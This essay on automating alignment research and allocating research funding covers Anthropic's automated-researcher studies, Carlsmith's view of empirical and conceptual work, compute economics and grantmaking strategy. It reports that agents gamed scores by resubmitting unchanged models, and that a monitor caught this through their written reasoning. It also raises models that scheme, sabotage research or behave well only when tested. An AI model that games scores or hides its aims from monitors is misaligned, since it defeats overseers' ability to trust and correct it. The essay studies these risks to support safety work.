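Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results for the two best methods on mathematics and coding, after some hyperparameter tuning but no change to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and its coding score was about double that of the human-tuned methods. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

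Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one that weighs the teacher's label against the student model's prediction. That method's reported score is only 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

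Wen and colleagues attribute the failure at least partly to their set-up. They measured Sonnet 4's preferences from a single-token choice between A and B, and these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Letting the model reason first might have helped. One failed trial doesn't show that the other methods would fail too, but it was the April study's only attempt to confirm its results on a production model.

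### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

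The rules were stricter than in April. Agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions. Before each run, they had to describe the method in a short paper, which they couldn't change after seeing the result. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the description.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of one gap and 10% of another scores 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

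| Behaviour | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
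| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 221 | 26% |

The agents succeeded on all ten behaviours. If we count only the ten winning methods as hits, the hit rate across roughly 1,600 methods was 0.6%, though many of the others also helped.

The improvements carried over better than in April. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters. They also mostly held under Petri, a tool in which one model generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods didn't carry over, so using several seems to have been important.

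Some of the methods probably made the models worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. If the methods had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall by chance about one time in a thousand.

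### Comparison with experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents' advantage could come entirely from testing more ideas, so it doesn't show that a typical agent idea was better than a typical human one. People submitted about four ideas per behaviour and couldn't revise them, while the agents tested about 150 and learned from the results. If all these ideas were equally good on average and their scores were independent, the best of 150 would beat the best of four 97% of the time, and would win on all seven behaviours 83% of the time.

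Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas were better starting points than the agents' own. They began 30 searches from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, which seems to conflict with the April result. This may be because the April hints were vague enough for agents to drop what wasn't working, while the human ideas were specific. The agents in August also started with a shared survey of the literature.

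Cheating was less of a problem than in April. The monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

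This production result is much more encouraging than April's, but the comparison is biased in Sonnet 5's favour. Sonnet 5 chose its best attempt using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, and that audit covered only ten of the many behaviours that Anthropic's full training has to deal with.

### Problems without a score

All these successes depend on problems whose results can be graded automatically. Because a computer scores each method, five agents can try 150 in two days without needing good judgement about which will work. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

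Even performance gap recovered can be calculated only on practice problems whose answers people already know, because researchers need correct labels to measure the strong ceiling. Nobody will have those labels for tasks beyond human ability, and anyone who did wouldn't need a weak teacher. Researchers therefore have to hope that a method that does well on the practice problems will also work where nobody can check the answers.

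Slow tests are another limit. If a kind of misbehaviour appeared only after an agent had worked for five days, five automated researchers, each running one test at a time, would need 150 days to try 150 methods. They would also have no benchmark for a behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

Faster research can make things worse when people have to judge the results. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss the researchers' errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of serious errors would miss one if agents made ten, and a hundred if they made a thousand.

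### Empirical and conceptual alignment work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields, people can judge results by whether a number goes up or down, as with performance gap recovered. In most experimental science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can test each interpretation with further experiments. He calls alignment research of this second kind empirical. An example is checking whether a probe that detects deception in one setting still detects it in another.

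Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, at least until after they need the answer. His examples include identifying ways that AI could become dangerous, clarifying what agency is, and building an overall case that a system is safe. Conceptual work can become testable. For instance, early proposals for supervising advanced AI through debate were conceptual, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

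Carlsmith thinks it is better to start by automating empirical work. Humanity has a good record of evaluating experimental science but a poor one in philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last for centuries. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI's scientific work. Once AI can do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts, he argues, people can use a great deal of that research to find out when to trust AI's conceptual work.

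This might help people check research better, for example by splitting it into smaller claims or having AI models argue over its weaknesses. Agents could run thousands of experiments to test which of these methods catch planted errors. It might also help people learn more about the AI that produced the research. If interpretability tools and behavioural tests showed that a model reasons honestly wherever people can check it, and gave good grounds to expect the same elsewhere, people would have some reason to trust its arguments about questions they can't settle.

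Anthropic makes a similar argument for its choice of problem. If agents find a weak-to-strong method that works across many subjects, researchers could use it to train models to judge vaguer things, such as whether a research project is worth doing.

Carlsmith raises several difficulties himself. Experiments that test ways of checking research need questions with known answers, and the subjects most like conceptual alignment research have few of them. There may also be a limit to what people can check, even with help. He gives the example of a large team of ordinary online workers assessing a new result in string theory, who may make no progress even if they divide up the work and listen to AI models debate it. A model secretly pursuing its own aims could also sabotage the research, or behave well whenever it suspects a test.

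The order of work is also open to dispute, because someone has to decide what an experiment should measure before agents can run it, and that decision is often conceptual. If researchers misunderstand deception, their agents may spend months improving a detector for the wrong thing. Carlsmith agrees that conceptual work helps here, but he is cautiously optimistic that reaching expert-level automated researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

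The evidence so far supports only the first part of his plan. Anthropic's agents have done well on problems whose results can be scored, and even there they found tricks nobody had foreseen. Their results don't yet show that progress on such problems makes AI better at judging conceptual work. AI judges did poorly on safety proposals in Anthropic's TASTE test. A more direct test would be to use the best weak-to-strong method to train models to assess arguments in an area where experts later found out who was right, then check whether the models' assessments improved.

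### When agents supply the labour

If agents make research labour cheap, computing power for experiments could become the scarcest input. It may already cost more than the agents' model fees. The April experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour for model fees and computing, while model fees in the August study were about $4 an hour. If the fees were similar in April, more than 80% of the money was spent on computing for experiments.

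When computing power is fixed, the benefit of cheap labour depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how strongly a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power. A company that minimises its costs would use the same amount of computing power per researcher as before if the elasticity were 0, twice as much if it were 1, and six times as much if it were 2.58.

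A standard formula for research output from computing power *K* and labour *L* is

output = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ* and *σ* is the elasticity

The two halves mean that labour and computing power start out equally important. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if only labour grows.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
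| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Even unlimited labour could only double output if the elasticity is 0.5, but if it is 2.58, enough agents could make up for almost any shortage of computing power.

The top and bottom rows match the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu got from their data on four AI companies: 2.58 for raw computing power and about zero for near-frontier experiments.

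The two results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, while the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies put a growing share of their spending into computing power, which looks like what they would do if it were a cheaper substitute for researchers. But considering the price of experiments instead, companies spent a growing share on them even as each one became more expensive, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

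The second model is right only if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments. A company whose research computing is a third of what it used to train its largest model can't run even one experiment at full size. If experiments a thousandth as large are equally informative, it can run 333. Whitfill and Wu assume that this factor stays constant, but agents that became better at designing small experiments would raise it, and computing would then limit research less.

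Newer figures cast doubt on their assumption that companies used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't by itself change the estimated elasticity, but it would matter if the true ratio had changed over the years.

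Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power each research team gets. Using AI agents as the labour would make this experiment cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

Several recent papers examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That is only 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues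 think the staff's figure is probably too high. However, they also think the gain per point is rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. However, its model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments need, so it can't be used to judge whether experiments will become the bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on that question as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

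The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

This estimate is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark index gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra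 year.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. This is some evidence that labour and computing power aren't needed in strictly fixed proportions. It isn't conclusive, because computing for experiments may also have grown, and Tadepalli has argued elsewhere that research computing explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check either view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

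Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest. If conceptual alignment work doesn't also speed up, it will fall behind progress in models. During a theorist's three-year project, models would advance as much as they would have in six years at the old rate.

### What small models can and can't show

Alignment researchers can run many experiments on small models without much computing power, but the results are useful for understanding large models only if both misbehave for the same reasons. Chen and colleagues used a model to study a behaviour only if its score on every benchmark was between 0.05 and 0.9 before they trained it. A model that scored higher had too little room to improve, and one that scored lower might lack an ability that the behaviour requires. For example, a model that loses track of a long conversation can't carry out a secret plan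 during one.

Small models meet this standard for research on sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection. They are also good enough for comparing a probe with a sparse autoencoder or testing how a change in training data affects behaviour.

They are much less useful for studying misbehaviour that appears only when a capable agent works for days, or for learning whether an alignment method survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether methods survive such training, even on their larger models. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary training turned out to produce scheming models, researchers might have to compare many versions of it, which could quickly require enormous computing power.

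Researchers can sometimes get round this by training a small model to misbehave, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden objective for other teams to find. This tests whether a detector can find behaviour that researchers trained into a model on purpose, but behaviour that develops by itself in a larger model may look different in the model's internals.

Good ideas can also fail when tested on small models. Wen and colleagues think that some of the directions that failed in April might work on more capable models. Testing a method at several sizes helps with both kinds of error. If it closes 60% of a gap at 2 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 40% at 14 billion, there is little reason to expect it to do much for a model a hundred times larger. If the percentage rises with size instead, an expensive test is justified. But researchers can't use trends from small models to predict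 a behaviour that none of those models has shown.

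## Building an alignment research portfolio from these cases

A research portfolio is the set of directions a funder or laboratory divides its money, people and computing power among. To choose one, it helps to know how often ideas work, what resources a test takes and what limits researchers. The table gives these details for the main cases so far. Few of the studies measured which input was scarcest, so the last column is partly a judgement.

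| Case | Denominator | Standard of success | Hit rate | Cost per test | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 published papers | New code confirmed 75% of the claims | 63.5% | Not reported | Raff's time |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 reproducible papers | Consistently beat older methods | 0% | Not reported | Working code and data |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 published Transformer changes | Passed a strict test and still trained in a larger model | 5% | 128 chip-hours | Computing power |
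| Karpathy's autoresearch | About 700 changes tested | Lowered the error and helped a larger model | 3% | About 5 minutes of training | Computing time |
| Si, Hashimoto and Yang | 43 ideas carried out | Reviewers' score of 6 out of 10 | Not reported | About $2,700 in pay | Researchers' time |
| DeepScientist | About 1,100 ideas tested | Beat the published method | 1.9% | About $90 | Code that runs properly |
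| ScientistTwo | 107 problems | Beat the published method | 80% | $3,765 per problem | Unclear |
| Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | About 1,600 methods tested | Best method for one of ten behaviours | 0.6% | 30 minutes on one GPU | Reliable scores |
| Anthropic Fellows | Fellows | Produced a paper | Over 80% | About $125,000 per fellow | Mentors' time |
| MIRI, 2017 to 2020 | Unpublished | Less confusion about key concepts | Unknown | Unknown | A way to judge results |

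Most of these hit rates aren't comparable. Karpathy's 3% and DeepScientist's 1.9% are the closest match, because in both cases an agent tested its own ideas against a computed score, but Karpathy's agent mostly adjusted code that already worked, while DeepScientist tried to build new methods. Zhao and colleagues' 5% covers only published ideas. The two rates of about 80% count problems and people instead of ideas. The 0.6% for Anthropic's agents counts only the best method for each behaviour, so it would be the same if all 1,600 methods had worked.

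None of these cases shows how often new alignment ideas work on problems where no score measures success. Planners have to guess that rate, and should check whether their decision would change if it were 10% rather than 1%. The scarcest input is often a better guide to spending than the guessed rate. Zhao and colleagues could have benefited from more computing power, but more GPUs would not have fixed DeepScientist's broken code.

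### Choosing what to test first

Suppose a group has several ideas for solving one problem and will use only the best one that works. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the order of testing with the highest expected payoff after costs. In its model, Pandora pays to open closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize, and keeps only the best prize she finds.

Each box has an index *z*, the certain reward that would be exactly as good as the chance to open the box. If opening it costs *c* and the prize is *x*, then *z* satisfies

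*c* = average of max(*x* − *z*, 0)

An idea that is worth *V* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, beats *z* by an average of *p*(*V* − *z*). Setting this equal to *c* gives

index = *V* − *c*/*p*

The group tests ideas in order from highest index to lowest and stops once it has found something worth more than the index of every remaining idea. It skips any idea with a negative index, because the test would use more resources than its result is worth on average.

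| Idea | Value if it works | Chance of working | Index if a test costs 1 | Index if a test costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 | 2% | 50 | −50 |
| Routine idea | 10 | 50% | 8 | 4 |

When a test costs 1, the group should test the long shot first, even though its expected profit is only 1 and the routine idea's is 4. If the long shot works, the group doesn't need the routine idea. When a test costs 3, the group should test only the routine idea.

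Each extra unit of cost lowers an idea's index by 1/*p*, which is 50 for the long shot and 2 for the routine idea. Long shots therefore fall down the list fastest as tests become more expensive. An idea leaves the list when a test costs more than *p* × *V*, which is 2 for the long shot and 5 for the routine idea. A long shot worth 250 would stay on the list up to the same test cost as the routine idea, so even a group with expensive tests should try a few long shots if the payoff is big enough.

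The order makes almost no difference in this example, and deciding which ideas to leave out matters much more. Starting with the long shot yields 4.92 on average, compared with 4.90 for starting with the routine idea, because the group saves a test only the 1 time in 50 that the long shot works.

Order matters more when early success is likelier. In Weitzman's example, a company can spend 15 to develop a technology that will save it either 55 or 100, with equal probability. It can also spend 20 on a second technology that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Ignoring delays, Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) calculate in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* that the company gains 78 on average if it starts with the second technology and 75 if it starts with the first, even though the first looks better by most ordinary standards.

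If all the ideas would be equally valuable, the group should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. At the same hourly cost, an idea with a 2% chance that takes 20 hours to test goes before one with a 5% chance that takes 100.

### Where the rule breaks down

Weitzman assumed that the searcher can eventually open every box. But a theorist who can run only one test this year should choose the routine idea, because its expected profit is higher.

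The rule also assumes that the result of testing one idea gives the group no information about its other ideas. When ideas share a premise, it can be worth starting with one with a low index if testing it would show whether the premise is true. Weitzman thought this plausible but couldn't turn it into a simple rule. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later proof that, if the searcher has to learn from past examples how the prizes are related, no efficient procedure can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn.

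Learning from failures doesn't always make the rule suboptimal, though. In *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) proved that an index of this kind remains optimal for many ways of learning during the search.

The rule also applies to pilots. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when a searcher can inspect a box in stages, the best policy is to recalculate its index after each stage and always continue with the box that has the highest index. Suppose a full test costs 3, and a pilot that costs 0.3 rejects 80% of bad ideas and no good ones. Only about 22% of ideas then need the full test, so the average cost per idea falls to 0.95. This raises the long shot's index from −50 to 53, so a pilot can make an idea worth testing when the full test alone would be too expensive.

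Weitzman's rule doesn't suit a problem that needs several successes at once. A company might need to detect deception, train it away and show that the training lasted. An excellent detector wouldn't make up for failing at the other two. When every part has to work, the company should start with the part where it is likely to find a fatal problem soonest.

### The step most likely to end the project

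Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first, then reach the hard part and have to scrap the plan. He now starts with the step that gives the most information per hour. He made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he credits other changes too.

A hypothetical project to detect deception from a model's internal activity has four steps, all of which must succeed. The last column shows each step's chance of failure divided by the time the step takes.

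| Step | Hours | Chance of success | Chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a readable signal of deception | 20 | 40% | 3% |
| Show that the detector works in an unfamiliar setting | 40 | 30% | 1.8% |
| Build a full dataset of honest and deceptive answers | 80 | 90% | 0.13% |
| Build a tool that runs the detector in everyday use | 60 | 95% | 0.08% |

The project has about a 10% chance of success whatever order its parts are done in. A researcher who starts with the parts most likely to succeed will build the tool and the dataset first, and will spend an average of 167 hours before finishing or giving up. Following the order in the table takes 52 hours on average. The detector needs some data, so the researcher has to write a couple of hundred examples by hand at the start. If that takes ten hours, the average rises to 62 hours.

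In a 2,000-hour year, the researcher could attempt about 32 such projects instead of 12. If their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 73% to 97%.

These calculations assume that the researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a step. If problems can appear at any time, Steinhardt takes the step's chance of success, *p*, and divides the logarithm of 1/*p* by the number of hours. This method gives the same order here but can give a different one when two steps are close.

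Steinhardt also suggests estimating the best a system could do by giving one part of it information it wouldn't have in real use. Before checking whether the deception detector transfers to an unfamiliar setting, the researcher could train another detector on labelled examples from that setting. If that one fails even with those labels, a detector trained elsewhere almost certainly will too.

A failure is most useful when the researcher finds out why it happened. One bad detector rules out very little, because there are thousands of other ways to build one. But if the researcher discovers that the model doesn't represent its answers as false, every detector that relies on such a signal will fail on those questions. Steinhardt is less keen than most people on publishing negative results unless they come with an explanation like this. Unexplained failures still help in estimating how often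 ideas work, but an explanation can save another researcher months of work.

### Many small bets

Funders also have to decide how many groups to support, and for how long. One approach is to make many small grants and give more money to the projects that go well. Like a pilot, a small first grant can reveal that an idea isn't worth a large one.

Manifund, a nonprofit, gives individuals budgets to make such grants. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four of these people gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and soon received a $160 million grant. Manifund estimates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on the whole program.

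That estimate measures how much money Timaeus later attracted, which may have little to do with whether its ideas work. Manifund was also raising money for the scheme when it published the figure, and it chose its examples after seeing which grants had gone well.

Small grants also take a lot of staff time. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security this year, up from $351 million in 2025. Spending that much would take about 7,000 grants the size of Timaeus's, and staff time is already the funder's main limit. Manifund replies that part-time grantmakers are easier to add than professional staff, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This seems plausible for people who know of promising researchers that a large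 funder has missed.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued for "hits-based giving". It was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. For example, it would value a grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as highly as one certain to prevent 500.

Its best argument is that a funder who demands strong evidence or expert agreement will rule out many of the greatest successes. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when the subject was too controversial for most other funders. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people often credit with saving over a billion lives. Successes this large could make up for many failures.

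A good long shot is hard to tell from an overconfident guess. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem, and also that its historical examples might reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the successes. Peter Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016) proposed studying how often such giving succeeds.

A funder can't quickly learn from its own grants how often they succeed. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, there is still a 12% chance that 20 grants will all fail. It would take 29 straight failures to cast doubt on the 10% figure at the usual 5% threshold, and some grants take a decade to judge. Funders should therefore write down their predictions when they make each grant, along with any early signs that would change their minds.

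### A few large organisations

Coefficient Giving now makes some very large initial grants. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, whose *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the process took only six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several kinds of theory and experiment.

Resolution's founders argue that ideas from different areas can fill each other's gaps. Suppose researchers want to supervise advanced AI by having two models debate while a person judges. They might use game theory to show that honest arguments would win if both models played as well as possible. Learning theory could then help them establish whether training would get the models to play that way. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, the groups will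 have six chances to combine results like these.

A large organisation can also afford engineers and the security that AI companies may require before sharing their strongest models. A hundred small groups would each find it much harder to pay for these.

However, colleagues in one organisation may come to make the same mistakes. Resolution hopes to prevent this by giving several research directors substantial control over their own teams. It also admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It doesn't plan to train people early in their careers, though one of them may have the next unusual idea.

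The grant comes in stages, with $108 million guaranteed and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Neither condition requires any of the ideas to work. To follow successive halving, a funder would make some of the later money depend on research results, such as whether a theory's predictions held in a larger model.

### Theory that nobody can test yet

Funding whatever produces early results biases a portfolio towards easy problems. John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field has drifted towards such problems because people who work on them have results to show.

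He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get a model to report what it knows, even when it could fool anyone checking its answers. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees no way to make progress and moves to another field. Bob works on AI debate and gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep funding him. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem is more important than Alice's.

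Weitzman's rule has the same bias. If nobody can test an idea before they need it, the cost of testing is effectively infinite and the idea never reaches the top of the list. This is a good argument for a separate theory fund that doesn't require early experimental results.

Wentworth recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, because in his experience they can often find a way to start on the hardest problems. Similarly, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project to fund work outside the large laboratories, including conceptual approaches.

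The main objection is that a funder can't easily tell whether an untestable theory is any good. Outsiders could not judge MIRI's unpublished research, for example. Wentworth also assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems and doesn't try to prove it in the essay.

Other researchers think that ordinary experimental work contributes more than he allows. In June 2026 the forum post *PSA* claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence, though its authors later called the title unnecessarily provocative. One commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work, counting research on supervision, honesty and understanding current models. The commenter welcomed more foundational theory but thought it would be "a huge mistake" to dismiss incremental progress.

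They disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. Another commenter accepted that theory has a poor record when nobody can test it, but preferred it anyway because testing a method on a superintelligence means building one first. If lessons from current models carry over, researchers can test methods on those models instead, and such experiments deserve most of the funding. If they don't, even a perfect record on current models would be weak evidence that a method will work on a superintelligence.

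A theory fund could reduce Wentworth's problem by paying Alice for a clear explanation of why an approach fails. The explanation would help the next person, and experts could judge it even though there is no experiment to run. The funding would give Alice a reason to stay in the field.

### Paying for evaluation

AI agents can produce results faster than people can check them, which strengthens the case for spending more on evaluation. Resolution's founders say the key to automating alignment research is to distinguish real progress from apparent progress. They want to screen ideas with both mathematics and experiments, so that one may catch errors that the other misses. If each check passes 10% of bad ideas and the checks' mistakes are independent, 1% of bad ideas will pass both.

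Better evaluation doesn't produce new ideas, and it often depends on experienced researchers who would otherwise be coming up with them. It can also give false confidence if the score measures the wrong thing. Resolution's founders expect their proofs to cover only simplified cases, so even a formally correct proof would need experimental support.

### Variety among the ideas

Whichever approach a funder chooses, the funded projects should rest on different premises. In the earlier example, a hundred ideas that shared one doubtful premise had a 20% chance of producing at least one hit. Spreading them evenly over five independent premises, each as doubtful as the original, would raise that chance to 62% without changing the expected number of hits.

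Varied ideas also seem to help AI agents. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 attempts at tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. They measured variety by the kinds of model an agent planned to train in its first five ideas. Agents built on the stronger language models considered 3.5 kinds on average and did better than the others, which averaged 2.8.

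That comparison can't show whether variety caused the better results, so they ran an experiment with one language model and two agent designs. They told some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that earned a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one design and 8.4 for the other. But they had also removed an instruction to move from simple ideas to advanced ones, so some of the drop may have come from losing the advanced ideas.

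*FML-bench* (2025) similarly found that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more varied approaches tended to do better. When the agent stayed the same and the language model changed, variety was not decisive, because the models also differed in reasoning and coding ability.

Agents may not produce much variety by themselves. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 agent-generated ideas in 12 fields of science with papers by people. The agents had explicit instructions to produce novel ideas, but within each research area, their ideas differed from one another in meaning 7.5% less than the human papers did. The agents' ideas were also 21% closer than later human work to the papers the agents had started from.

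Mathematics was the only field where the AI ideas weren't less spread out than the human papers. This is mildly encouraging for alignment theory.

Tang and Yang used four fairly small open models and GPT-5.4, so newer models might do better. But GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the five and produced the narrowest range of ideas. Part of the gap with human papers may reflect a uniform writing style, since the comparison used the text of each idea. Combining ideas from different models would close only about a third of the gap.

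AI systems may propose a narrow range of ideas partly because they favour ones they can carry out. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several ways of generating research proposals and found that systems designed to run whole projects produced the most feasible ideas. One of them, The AI Scientist, also produced the least original ideas when it used GPT-5.4.

Safe choices can reduce output in the long run. *Exploit or Explore?* studied how laboratories that work out the shapes of molecules divided their resources, and its simulations suggest that they would have produced substantially less if they had never explored. The size of the effect may not carry over to alignment, which is a different kind of research.

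For now, it seems sensible for people to supply the premises and AI agents to test many variations of each. Giving each agent a different vague hint, as Anthropic did in April, is an easy way to begin.

### Dividing one budget

Suppose an alignment group has $1 million for a year. It sets aside $200,000 for theory that it can't test, enough to support one or two theorists, and spends the remaining $800,000 on screening ideas, running initial tests and confirming apparent hits.

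Assume 5% of the group's ideas would work. An expert spends an hour rating each idea, at a cost of $100, and the group tests only the top tenth. If the expert picks the better of two ideas 65% of the time, the hit rate among tested ideas rises to 11%, as calculated earlier. Each test costs $5,000, detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. Another team then spends $20,000 to retest each apparent hit on a larger model, with the same error rates.

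For every idea it tests, the group therefore spends $1,000 on screening, $5,000 on the test and an average of $2,650 on confirmation. The next table shows the resulting budget and two ways the group could respond if AI agents cut the cost of an initial test to $500. Screening and confirmation costs are assumed to stay the same, because they depend on experts and large models.

| | Tests cost $5,000 | Tests cost $500 | Tests cost $500, theory doubled |
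|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | $92,000 | $193,000 | $145,000 |
| Initial tests | $462,000 | $96,000 | $72,000 |
| Confirmation | $245,000 | $511,000 | $383,000 |
| Untestable theory | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Ideas tested | 92 | 193 | 145 |
| Good ideas confirmed | 6.5 | 13.6 | 10.2 |

Making tests ten times cheaper only doubles the number of confirmed good ideas. Confirmation becomes the largest expense, and an expert has to rate more than 1,900 ideas, which takes a year of full-time work. If a language model could rate them as well as the expert for $1 each, the group could test about 250 ideas and confirm nearly 18 good ones.

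With tests that take fewer resources, the group could double its theory budget and still confirm more good ideas than before. No formula gives the right share for theory, but a group that expects to learn little about superintelligence from current models has a strong reason to choose the third column. Some of its theory may become testable as agents improve, and the group can then move that work into the ordinary budget.

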